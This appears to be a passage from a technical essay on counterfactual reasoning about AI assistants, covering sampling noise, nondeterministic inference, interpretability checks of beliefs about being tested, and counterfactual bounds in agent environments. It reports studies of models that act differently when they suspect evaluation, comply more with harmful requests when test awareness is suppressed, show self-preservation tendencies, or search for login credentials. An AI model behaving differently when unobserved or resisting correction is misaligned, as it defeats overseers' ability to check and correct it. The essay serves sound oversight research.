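| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
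| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.98 to 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The second row is awkward for Beckers. Suppose an assistant deletes a file on a one-in-a-hundred draw, and the alternative prompt only adds the word "please", which leaves the probability unchanged. On the fresh-run view, there is a 99% chance that adding "please" would have saved the file, and the same is true of any other edit that leaves the probability unchanged. This is a consistent account of a fluke, but it makes every word of the prompt look like a cause of the loss. Gumbel-max gives the more natural answer that "please" would have made no difference. In the last two rows, the alternative prompt makes the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible, so the choice of method hardly matters.

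### Why temperature zero still gives different replies

Setting a sampler's *temperature* to zero removes the random draw, but the same prompt can still produce different replies in practice. Temperature controls how strongly the sampler favours likely tokens, and at zero it always takes the most likely one. If the prompt alone determined the reply, all three readings would give the same answer.

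The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so if it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme case in which adding eight numbers in shuffled orders produced 102 different results.

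Thinking Machines Lab found that the operations a language model normally uses when generating text have a fixed order, and that a graphics processor (GPU) repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result each time. This rules out a common explanation for why the order changes between two runs of the same prompt, which is that a GPU does many calculations at once and they finish in an unpredictable order.

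Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes, so the number of other users' requests can affect the last digits of each result, although the words in those requests don't. In the causal model, server traffic is therefore another background variable, and one that users can't see.

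A tiny numerical difference matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run of the same question, "have" led 46.65% to 46.64%, so the reply continued with a different word.

After that, the two texts can diverge quickly. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) processed 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two replies to a request were typically identical for the first few hundred tokens, and some matched for all 512. Once a single token differed, most pairs had almost nothing in common from that point on.

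Long replies have more chances to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The table gives the standard deviation across those combinations for two of the models on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems. The first model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Number format | Accuracy (percentage points) | Length of reply (tokens) |
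|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16-bit (BF16) | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 16-bit (BF16) | 1.71 | 211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32-bit | 0 | 0 |

Accuracy varied much less on another mathematics test, MATH500, where the reasoning model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. These experiments changed the hardware as well as the batch size, so they overstate how much replies would vary on one fixed machine. Thinking Machines Lab ran a test closer to that situation, in which 1,000 identical runs gave 80 different outputs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

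### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on a GPU, to be *batch-invariant*, meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Only three kinds of operation need rewriting, because the others don't involve long sums. Morph reports that all 1,000 outputs matched once the lab used these kernels.

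LMSYS built them into SGLang and ran its own tests of 50 trials each. Some tests produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but every test produced only one in deterministic mode. Combined with the seeded sampler, this makes runs repeatable at any temperature.

Making answers repeatable slows the server down, because the fastest way to add up a list often depends on how much other work the GPU has. LMSYS puts the slowdown at 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and 34.35% on average for its own, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Gond and colleagues measured a 24–36% loss of throughput, the number of tokens a server processes per second, when every request ran in SGLang's deterministic mode. They also found that one request that needs a repeatable answer can slow down all the others. The server generated 931 tokens per second with 11 ordinary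 requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, avoids most of this slowdown by checking the output afterwards. It generates text with the ordinary fast kernels, then recalculates a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token doesn't match, the system discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the normal speed. When every request in a job had to be repeatable, it recalculated at most 11% of the tokens, and usually far fewer.

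Yuan and colleagues suggest the simpler measure of storing the weights in 16 bits but doing the arithmetic in 32. This makes near-ties much less likely to flip, although it can't guarantee identical results.

### What better records would settle

Numerical variation is an engineering problem with known solutions. If a developer runs a model in a deterministic mode and logs the full prompt, the sampler settings and the seed, an engineer can later reproduce the reply exactly and see what a changed prompt would have produced. The log also has to identify the hardware and software, because the kernels may round differently on another GPU or in another version. The developer has to turn the mode on before anything goes wrong, because a later run in that mode is repeatable but may not round the same way as the original.

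People who use a model through a company's servers usually can't do any of this themselves. Hydari and Iqbal note that setting a seed there generally doesn't remove the variation from batching. This limits what outsiders can find out, though the company could remove the limit.

A missing seed is a similar gap. If an investigator knows that the sampler used Gumbel-max but nobody saved the noise, the correct probability that a replay of the yes/no example would have produced "yes" is 0.5. If the sampler instead put the likelier token first, the correct probability is 0. If the noise had been saved, the investigator could determine which answer the replay would have produced.

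Perfect records would not settle the dispute between Beckers and the others. Two people could agree on the weights, the code and every random number and still give different answers, because they mean different things by "would have". One is asking how the model tends to respond to the alternative prompt, and the answer is a probability of 0.3. The other is asking how this particular run would have gone with its randomness held fixed. If the alternative reply contains an extra word, answering the second question also requires choosing how to match the random numbers to the words, since a number originally used for one word may now be used for another.

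For the deleted file, an investigator can avoid most of the dispute by reporting the probability of deletion under each prompt and, if the logs allow it, the result of an exact replay. The probabilities show whether a backup request would have made deletion less likely, and the replay shows whether the same software, given that request and the same random numbers, would have kept this file.

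## The objection that questions about beliefs and goals are not written in the weights

An exact replay shows what an assistant would have done after a stated change to its prompt. Safety questions are often about a change to its beliefs or goals instead. Suppose the assistant is partway through deleting files when its operator tells it to stop, and it stops. Someone might ask whether it would also have stopped if it had believed that nobody was watching, or if stopping had conflicted with its goal. Both questions are about *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

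Suppose an engineer wants to compute what an AI system would do if it believed nobody was watching. No number in the network is labelled as that belief, so the engineer first has to translate it into a definite change to the prompt, the activations or the weights. The objection is that the weights determine the result of each such change, but not which change is the right translation, so someone could know every weight and still be unable to answer the question.

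### Three translations of "if it believed it was not being tested"

Most of the evidence concerns belief about being tested. There are at least three ways to turn that belief off:

- **Edit the prompt**, by removing signs of a test or adding a statement that this isn't one.
- **Change an internal representation**, by finding a pattern of activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary use and weakening it while the prompt stays the same. Adding or subtracting such a pattern is known as *activation steering*.
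- **Retrain the model** until it no longer treats prompts like this one as tests.

A toy assistant shows how the answers can differ. It stops when an internal signal *t* is 1, which happens if the standing instructions mention a test or the request looks like one. In the recorded session, both cues were present and the assistant stopped.

| Translation | Value of *t* | Does it stop? |
|---|---|---|
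| Delete the mention of a test | 1, because the request still looks like one | Yes |
| Force *t* to 0 | 0 | No |
| Retrain | Depends on the training data | Depends on the training data |

Removing both cues would give the same answer as forcing *t* to 0. But a real prompt may contain cues that nobody has noticed.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) compared prompt edits with steering on a real network. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the symbol.

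| Type of prompt | No edit | Prompt says it is in deployment | Prompt says it is not an evaluation | Steering towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Both sentences seem like fair ways to tell a model that it isn't being tested, but on exam questions the first had almost no effect and the second removed the symbol almost completely. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that the first is compatible with a test, since people can also evaluate a model in deployment. The second may work so well partly because it uses the same word as the rule the model had learned.

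Steering also works differently from a prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt strongly affects the processing of some tokens and barely affects others, a pattern that popular steering methods don't reproduce. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering gave a model a personality trait about as well as a prompt did (scores of 90.8 and 87.9), but was much worse at making it imitate a public figure (51.4 against 89.1), probably because steering is bad at supplying knowledge that isn't already active in the context. A belief about being tested could include such knowledge, for example who is running the test and why.

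The gap between the two methods may arise partly because they were applied at different strengths. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes steering as a shift in the odds a model gives to a concept, and treats examples in the prompt similarly. On this account, if a prompt edit lowers the odds the model gives to being tested from 4:1 to 1:4, the right amount of steering should do the same, though someone would still have to choose the concept and the amount.

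Retraining departs furthest from the original question because it replaces the network that the question was about. A retrained network may also use the same representation differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied successive training stages of Olmo 3, a family of open models. After the first round of fine-tuning, the direction in activation space that separated test prompts from ordinary ones hardly moved (the cosine similarity between stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction). But steering along it had a larger effect on what the model said about being tested at each later stage. Anthropic similarly reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the effects of individual internal features often changed during the later stages of training.

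### An experiment that changed the internal signal

*Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) measures how a model's harmful behaviour changes when its internal signal of being tested changes. The paper uses "aware" without implying anything like human awareness. It studies three open reasoning models in four steps.

1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version of each named a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously invented one. A second language model then marked the passages where the model's reasoning considered whether this was a test.
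2. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell those passages from ones that dealt only with the task. It was right on 93–95% of passages it had not seen.
3. They found the 800 rows of weights most closely aligned with the probe's direction, and added or subtracted a multiple of that direction. This changes the internal signal by editing the weights directly, with no further training.
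4. They ran the edited models on 150 new pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University", and counted how often the model carried out the task.

The edit changed the models' reasoning as intended. With the signal suppressed, for example, Qwen3 mentioned being evaluated on 6.2% of held-out requests, down from 22.9%. The next table shows how often each model carried out the harmful task, in per cent.

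| Model | Invented name | Real name | Invented name, signal suppressed | Real name, signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 69.7 | 36.2 | 53.0 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3 | 37.5 | 20.1 | 68.0 | 41.8 |
| Distill-Qwen | 20.8 | 12.0 | 15.4 | 9.4 |

Suppose a model is asked to forge a transcript from "Test University", and we want to know what it would have done had it not suspected a test. We could translate this question by replacing the name with a real one, which makes all three models less likely to comply. We could instead suppress the signal, which also makes QwQ and Distill-Qwen less likely to comply but makes Qwen3 almost twice as likely to.

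Neither translation is a mistake. A real name makes the request look less like a test, but it also makes the harm real, a separate reason to refuse. Suppressing the signal leaves the invented name in place. Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that reasoning about tests had been holding back harmful actions in Qwen3. However, strengthening the signal also slightly raised Qwen3's compliance on real names, from 20.1% to 22.2%, so compliance doesn't simply fall as the signal gets stronger.

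### When a simple account correctly summarises a network

Asking what an AI system would do if it believed something assumes a simpler description of its network, in which a variable such as "thinks this is a test" influences what the system does. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a description is accurate. In the version in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* (Geiger, Potts and Icard, 2023), each variable in the simpler description, called the high-level model, corresponds to its own group of variables in the network. The high-level model is a correct summary if changing a group has the same effect in the network as changing the corresponding variable has in the high-level model.

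Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*:

1. Run the network on one input, the source, and save the activations of one group.
2. Run it on another input, the base, but replace that group's activations with the saved ones.
3. Make the same swap in the high-level model, by giving the corresponding variable the value it has on the source.
4. Check whether the two outputs match.

The share of swaps that match is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

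The XOR network from earlier is small enough to check completely. It has h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2·h2, and a positive y counts as a deletion. On one account, the network computes whether either input is 1 and whether both are, and deletes the file if "either" is true and "both" is false. In this account, h1 corresponds to "either" and h2 to "both", with any positive value counting as true.

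With (1,1) as the base and (1,0) as the source, swapping h2 sets it to 0. This gives y = 2, as before, so the network deletes the file. In the high-level account, "both" becomes false and "either" stays true, which also gives a deletion. Every other swap matches too, so the accuracy is 100%.

A second account is that the network reads x1 and then reverses it if x2 is 1. This account predicts the right output for every input, but it is wrong about the hidden layer. It requires the hidden activations to record x1, but the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce identical activations even though x1 differs between them. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out an account that input–output tests cannot.

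On a third account, the network counts how many inputs are 1 and deletes the file if the count is exactly one. If the count corresponds to h1 and h2 together, every swap matches again. The first and third accounts are both correct summaries and don't conflict, because the count determines "either" and "both".

### Rival accounts of one network

In larger networks, the accounts that pass can conflict. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any neural network if the mapping between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complex. In its experiments, interchange-intervention accuracy was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights.

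The proof assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinct. The XOR network violates this assumption, which is why the second account could fail there. Language models probably satisfy it, given the finding described earlier that different prompts lead to different hidden states.

Researchers can avoid this result by allowing only linear correspondences. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends causal abstraction but accepts that the verdict depends on which operations researchers allow on the network. It also notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. The linear restriction is therefore reasonable for now, but it is an extra assumption.

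*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a more general statistical argument. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.) It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that predicts the answers to a chosen set of causal questions about a network. The quality of an explanation is its average error over those questions:

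L(*e*) = average over questions *q* of the difference between the network's answer to *q* and *e*'s answer to *q*

The explanation is identifiable only if a single candidate has the lowest error. If two candidates tie for the lowest error, more data on the same questions won't separate them. Which candidates tie depends on the questions and on the kinds of explanation the researcher considers, so identifiability isn't a property of the network alone.

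The same work shows why a successful probe is weak evidence that a network uses a concept. Probes trained on BERT, an early language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of the model with random weights. A probe that separates tests from ordinary prompts might likewise detect differences in wording that any network would preserve.

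Heidari and colleagues found such a direction in all six models they studied. Steering along it could make models mention being tested more often. But on individual prompts, reading the direction was mostly no better than reading a random one for predicting whether a model would mention being tested.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a case that fits two rival explanations of why a model picks up on tests. The model may be scheming, meaning that it hides its real goals, or it may be sycophantic and look for what researchers expect. In GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, steering with sycophancy-related features increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering with scheming-related features. An experimenter who had tried only the scheming-related features might have taken the result as evidence of scheming.

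### Causes that hide each other

Some ambiguity arises because a network can produce the same output in several ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1.

A common way to test an explanation of a network's output is to keep the parts it names, set the rest to 0, and check whether the output stays the same. If part A and part B are each enough to produce the output, then "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" all pass. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the first two are equally simple.

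Intervening on the network does settle the question. If an engineer forces A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but it would output 0 if only B mattered. The corresponding test on B rules out the claim that only A matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

Compensation by later layers, which McGrath and colleagues measured in the experiment described earlier, looks similar but works differently. Suppose a backup, B, computes ReLU(X − A), and Y = A + B. B stays at 0 unless A falls below X. The table compares the two networks when X is 1.

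| Change | Y with two copies | Y with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 (A = 1, B = 0) |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set B to 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set both to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 and hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 |

Someone who removes one part at a time would conclude that neither part matters in either network. The last row distinguishes the two networks because holding B at its original value prevents it from compensating.

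A model might have two internal signals that it is being tested, or a later layer might rebuild a signal that an engineer has suppressed. So even if suppressing one signal leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, that behaviour may still depend on whether the model detects a test.

### What the reply offers someone checking corrigibility

People who hold that the weights fix a network's counterfactual behaviour can accept all of this. Every change in these examples had a computable result, and the results differed because the changes did. They can therefore attribute the ambiguity to the question rather than the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly distinguishes the effect of removing a given component, which has a unique value, from the claim that the mechanism is located in that component, which does not follow from the effect.

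The reply is correct and enough for some purposes. A checker can write down several translations, run them all and see whether the system accepts correction under each. If it does, it may not matter which translation best captures "believes".

There is some evidence of this kind about self-preservation, though it covers only internal edits. In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened three internal representations related to being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It also steered the model with unrelated directions, to check whether any disturbance would change behaviour. Cooperation with human misuse rose most, while the effects on self-preservation and power-seeking were limited.

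*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that suppressing test awareness in Nemotron 49B left its self-preservation score nearly unchanged, while strengthening it lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9%. Test awareness could therefore make the model look more willing to be replaced or shut down than it is. The nearly unchanged score after suppression offers limited reassurance, because words indicating awareness appeared in only 0.8% of the model's responses before suppression, so there may have been little to suppress.

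Editing a model's internal features can also have effects that don't match the features' labels. Anthropic steered Claude Mythos Preview along a feature for unsafe and risky code in a session where the model was searching for login credentials. Steering in either direction reduced the searching. When the feature was weakened, the model didn't consider the risky action and did the task by ordinary means. When it was moderately strengthened, the model refused more often. Someone who measured only the rate of searching would miss this difference.

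When translations disagree, the choice between them depends on what the checker needs to know. Prompt edits are the best guide to how a deployed system will respond to a stop order, because real use can produce the same internal states as these edits. But the model may classify all of a checker's prompts as tests, and then only an internal edit can show how it behaves when it does not. A cautious checker could require the system to stop under every translation, but the system might then fail the check because of an internal state that no real input would produce.

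"If correction conflicted with its goal" is harder to translate into a test. The checker could most simply put a goal in the standing instructions and then order the assistant to stop before reaching it. If the assistant stops, the checker learns that it ranks the stop order above that instruction, but not whether it would rank the order above an aim acquired in training. Alternatively, the checker can leave the network alone and choose a correction that conflicts with whatever the system already pursues. That requires knowing what the system pursues, and several accounts of its goals may fit the evidence.

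For example, one assistant might obey stop orders, while another seeks its operator's approval. Both would stop if the operator told them to and wanted them to. But if the operator had left an order to stop at midnight and would clearly be pleased to find the job finished in the morning, the first would stop and the second would keep working. The checker has to think of that case before using the weights to work out what each assistant would do.

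## The view that the uncertainty lies in the environment

Once a checker has written out a case such as the midnight stop order, the weights determine how the assistant responds to it, but not what that response leads to. If the assistant keeps working, it will read the results of its next commands, which depend on the disk, other systems and the operator. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) place the difficulty in the environment. They note that researchers can usually access an agent's internals and work out its alternative actions, but need a simulator to work out how the environment would have reacted.

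### One causal model for the agent and its environment

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, put an agent and its environment into a single structural causal model. Slightly simplified, it has two functions that take turns:

- action = π(history, ε)
- next state and observation = *f*(state, action, *u*)

The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The state is the full condition of the environment, including parts the agent has not seen. Each function has its own noise, ε for the agent and *u* for the environment.

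For an AI assistant, π is the network and its sampler, and ε is the sampling noise. A developer with the weights and good logs has both. The function *f* covers the operating system, websites, other people's software and the user, and usually nobody has written it down.

Suppose an engineer replays the session with the deleted file and adds a request for a backup.

1. The engineer runs the network on the changed request. It outputs a command that copies the file to a backup server. Everything needed for this step is in the log.
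2. The backup server returns a message, which might report success, a full disk or a timeout. The log contains no such message, because the assistant never ran this command in the real session.
3. The engineer needs that message to run the network again.

The weights still determine what the assistant would do after each possible message. For example, it might delete the original after a success and stop after an error. But if every command can have three results, ten commands can produce 3^10 = 59,049 different sequences, and the weights don't determine which of them would have happened. Unless the file survives in all of them, whether it would have survived depends on *f* and *u*.

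The log also becomes less informative as the imagined run moves away from the real one. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) shows this for environments modelled with Gumbel-max noise, the method described earlier for tokens. Each possible next state has its own noise value, and an observed step carries information only about states that could have followed it. Once the imagined run reaches a point where none of those states can come next, the counterfactual probabilities are the same as for a fresh run, so the answer is about sessions in general rather than this one. Kazemi and colleagues therefore limit their search to actions that keep the imagined run close enough to the log, which sometimes means accepting a worse outcome.

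### Knowing every probability is not enough

Suppose someone has studied the environment so thoroughly that they know the probability of every result of every action. The standard model for this is a *Markov decision process*, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, showed that even a fully specified process of this kind leaves counterfactuals non-identifiable. They give an example with four possible results:

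| Result | Probability under the actual action | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Result 2 occurred. Suppose the environment picks results the way the standard token sampler picks tokens, with one random number and a fixed order. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the same number gives result 3 under the alternative action. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the number was in the same range but gives result 4 under the alternative action. Each order gives a definite answer, but no data can distinguish between the two orders.

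The same problem came up with samplers, where reading the code resolves it, but that method isn't available for environments such as a patient's body or a busy road.

Oberst and Sontag wanted to find the patient records in which a treatment policy learned by a computer would probably have led to a very different outcome, so that doctors could review them. They proposed Gumbel-max because it excludes answers like the first one above, where the result switches from 2 to 3 although 3 has become less likely and 2 has not. They say that no data can test the Gumbel-max assumption.

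### A crash that another action might have avoided

Suppose a driverless car meets an obstacle and can swerve or brake. Swerving leads to a crash with probability 0.2 and braking with probability 0.1. The car swerves and crashes. Would braking have avoided the crash?

The answer depends on whether the two actions are dangerous in the same situations. The table shows three possibilities for 1,000 such encounters.

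| Relation between the two dangers | Crash either way | Crash only if it swerves | Crash only if it brakes | Chance that braking would have avoided this crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking fails only where swerving does | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 180 | 80 | 0.9 |
| Never both dangerous | 0 | 200 | 100 | 1 |

In every row, swerving causes 200 crashes and braking causes 100, so no trial of the two actions could distinguish the rows. In the first row, the crashes might be due to ice, which makes both actions risky. In the last row, swerving might fail when a car is alongside and braking might fail when a car is close behind, but there are never cars in both places at once. The general bounds for experiments give the same range, 0.5 to 1.

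Knowing the car's weights doesn't narrow this range. The weights determine how likely the car was to swerve, but the question sets the action to braking, whatever the network would have chosen. Camera footage of the road behind could narrow the range a great deal, because it shows part of the environment's state.

Assumptions about the environment can narrow it too. If braking never causes a crash that swerving would have avoided, only the first row remains and the answer is exactly 0.5. Oberst and Sontag proved that counterfactual stability implies this assumption when there are two outcomes, so Gumbel-max also gives 0.5.

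*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) makes a weaker pair of assumptions. The first is stability applied only to the outcome that actually occurred, which has no effect here. The second is *counterfactual monotonicity*, under which an outcome that occurred can't become less likely in the imagined case, and one that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. A crash after swerving therefore can't lower the chance of a crash after braking below its usual 0.1. This excludes the last row and gives a range of 0.5 to 0.9.

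The assumption is plausible for ice, but not if the car behind had fallen back because of whatever made swerving dangerous. Lally and colleagues accept that the assumption won't suit every environment, and also give the bounds without it.

### Bounds for longer runs

A real investigation usually involves many steps, each with many possible results. Earlier methods found the bounds by searching over every function that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action, and even 10 states and 4 actions give 10^40 such functions. Lally and colleagues proved that the search always reduces to short formulas. Without extra assumptions, these formulas give the same bounds as for a single experiment, where *p* is now the probability of the observed result and *q* is the probability of the result in question in the imagined situation. Their new contribution is a proof that the bounds can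 be applied to each combination separately, because one causal model can always satisfy all the constraints together. They also show that the Gumbel-max result about drifting away from the log doesn't hold in general. If *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the bounds run from 0 to 1 even when the imagined situation shares no possible next states with the real one, and Gumbel-max gives 0.5.

The next table gives the average width of the bounds in five simulated environments, leaving out results that the bounds rule out completely. A width of 0 means an exact answer, and a width of 1 means no information.

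| Environment | No extra assumptions | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GridWorld, more predictable version | 0.100 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld, less predictable version | 0.646 | 0.552 |
| Frozen Lake (navigation) | 0.359 | 0.307 |
| Aircraft (control) | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Sepsis (treatment) | 0.140 | 0.138 |

The two GridWorld rows are the most informative, because they describe the same navigation task with different amounts of randomness. The task's predictability affected the width far more than the assumptions did.

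Wide bounds get wider over several steps. If an alternative plan needs three things to go right, and each would have gone right with a probability between 0.5 and 1, the whole plan would have worked with a probability between 0.125 and 1.

Choosing one causal model hides this uncertainty. Lally and colleagues looked for actions that would have improved on recorded runs, once with Gumbel-max and once with the bounds. They then scored both sets of actions under the least favourable causal model that fitted the probabilities. In the sepsis simulation, the actions chosen with Gumbel-max scored −85 on average, and those chosen with the bounds scored 1,660. The comparison favours the bounds because that method optimises for the worst case, but it still shows how much a recommendation can depend on an untestable assumption.

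### When the probabilities are estimates

In practice, people estimate an environment's probabilities from a limited number of runs. In October 2026, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti extended the bounds to this case in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They replaced each probability with a confidence interval and found the widest range that any combination of values in those intervals allows.

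In the driving example, suppose trials show only that swerving causes a crash with a probability between 0.18 and 0.22, and braking with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12. The highest chance that braking would also have led to a crash is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Braking would therefore have avoided the crash with a probability between 0.33 and 1, or between 0.33 and 0.92 with the two extra assumptions. Small errors in the estimates lower the bottom of the range from 0.5 to 0.33.

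More data can remove this part of the uncertainty, but not the part that comes from the unknown causal model. To measure both parts in the more predictable GridWorld, the researchers took 100 recorded runs and calculated bounds on the total reward a better policy would have earned in each.

| Runs used to estimate the probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 183 | 398 |
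| 100,000 | 228 | 392 |
| 1,000,000 | 241 | 389 |
| Exact probabilities | 249 | 387 |

Increasing the number of runs from 10,000 to a million narrowed the gap from 215 to 148. Knowing the probabilities exactly would narrow it only to 138.

Wide bounds can still be useful for some questions. The same work finds the smallest number of changed actions that would have guaranteed a given average result under every causal model not ruled out. In one GridWorld run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have kept most of the counterfactual runs out of the fire, but none would have reached the goal. Changing two actions would have brought more than 60% of them to the goal. Gumbel-max often underestimated the number of changes needed.

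### What the log reveals about the environment's noise

These bounds assume that the only evidence about *u* is the observed next state. If that state is detailed enough, it may reveal most of the noise, which can make a counterfactual easier to work out than a forecast.

Buesing and colleagues tested a case where almost everything about the environment can be recovered. In their version of the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets but sees each square correctly only about a tenth of the time. The moves are deterministic, so only the starting layout has to be inferred, and a long enough record shows every square. No randomness then remains, so there are no rival causal models to choose between.

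*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) gives a similar example using the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over obstacles that appear at random. Someone forecasting a game has to guess which obstacles will come, but someone asking what would have happened if the dinosaur had jumped can see them in the recording. Kim and colleagues trained a model to generate the game's images, then used it either to generate new images of what came next or to edit the recorded ones. The edited images stayed much closer to the real obstacles, with a pixel error of 2.34, compared with 9.57 for the new images.

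This works because the obstacles don't depend on what the dinosaur does. Much of an assistant's environment is similarly independent of its actions, including the files already on the disk, but a user's next message responds to what the assistant has just written. The environment therefore contributes the most uncertainty where it reacts to the agent and its reaction to a different action can't be determined from the log.

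### An experiment that replays both kinds of noise

Farzaneh and colleagues tested how well an investigator can reconstruct the environment's noise when a language model controls a mobile phone network. An operator writes a request in plain language. The model, Llama 3 8B-Instruct, turns it into settings for a 5G base station: the number of users, the traffic per user, the length of the run and the rule for sharing capacity. The network runs with these settings and returns each user's data rate and delay every 0.2 seconds. The model then writes a report for the operator, who may wonder what would have happened with a different request.

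The method answers this in five steps.

1. The operator changes the request, for example by asking for more users.
2. The system looks up the noise behind the model's original choices. It knows this noise exactly, because the model uses Gumbel-max sampling and the system generated the noise itself.
3. It infers the network's noise. A small neural network, trained on many simulated runs, takes the recorded settings and measurements and proposes noise values that could have produced them.
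4. It replays the model on the new request with the original sampling noise, which gives new settings, and runs these in a simulator with the inferred noise.
5. The model writes a new report from the simulated measurements, again with its original sampling noise.

For comparison, Farzaneh and colleagues used two methods that ignore the recorded run. One sends the new request to the real system and runs it afresh. The other does the same in the simulator. The table gives the results for 100 test cases. Lower values are better for every measure except correlation.

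| Measure | Both kinds of noise replayed | Fresh run, real system | Fresh run, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate: mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Data rate: peak correlation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Data rate: error in share of time above 5 Mbps | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Delay: mean absolute error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Delay: peak correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Delay: error in share of time above 15 ms | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

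A simplified simulator with the right noise came closer to the truth than the real system with new noise, even though the simulator left out rapid changes in signal strength and small variations in queueing. For answering a question about one particular run, information about that run was more useful than a perfect copy of the environment.

GPT-4 then judged which method's report best matched the true one. It chose the replayed version in 92% of cases, the fresh run of the real system in 8% and the fresh simulation in none. Some of that lead may come from wording, since reusing the sampling noise tends to reproduce the same phrases. Wording doesn't affect the errors in the measurements.

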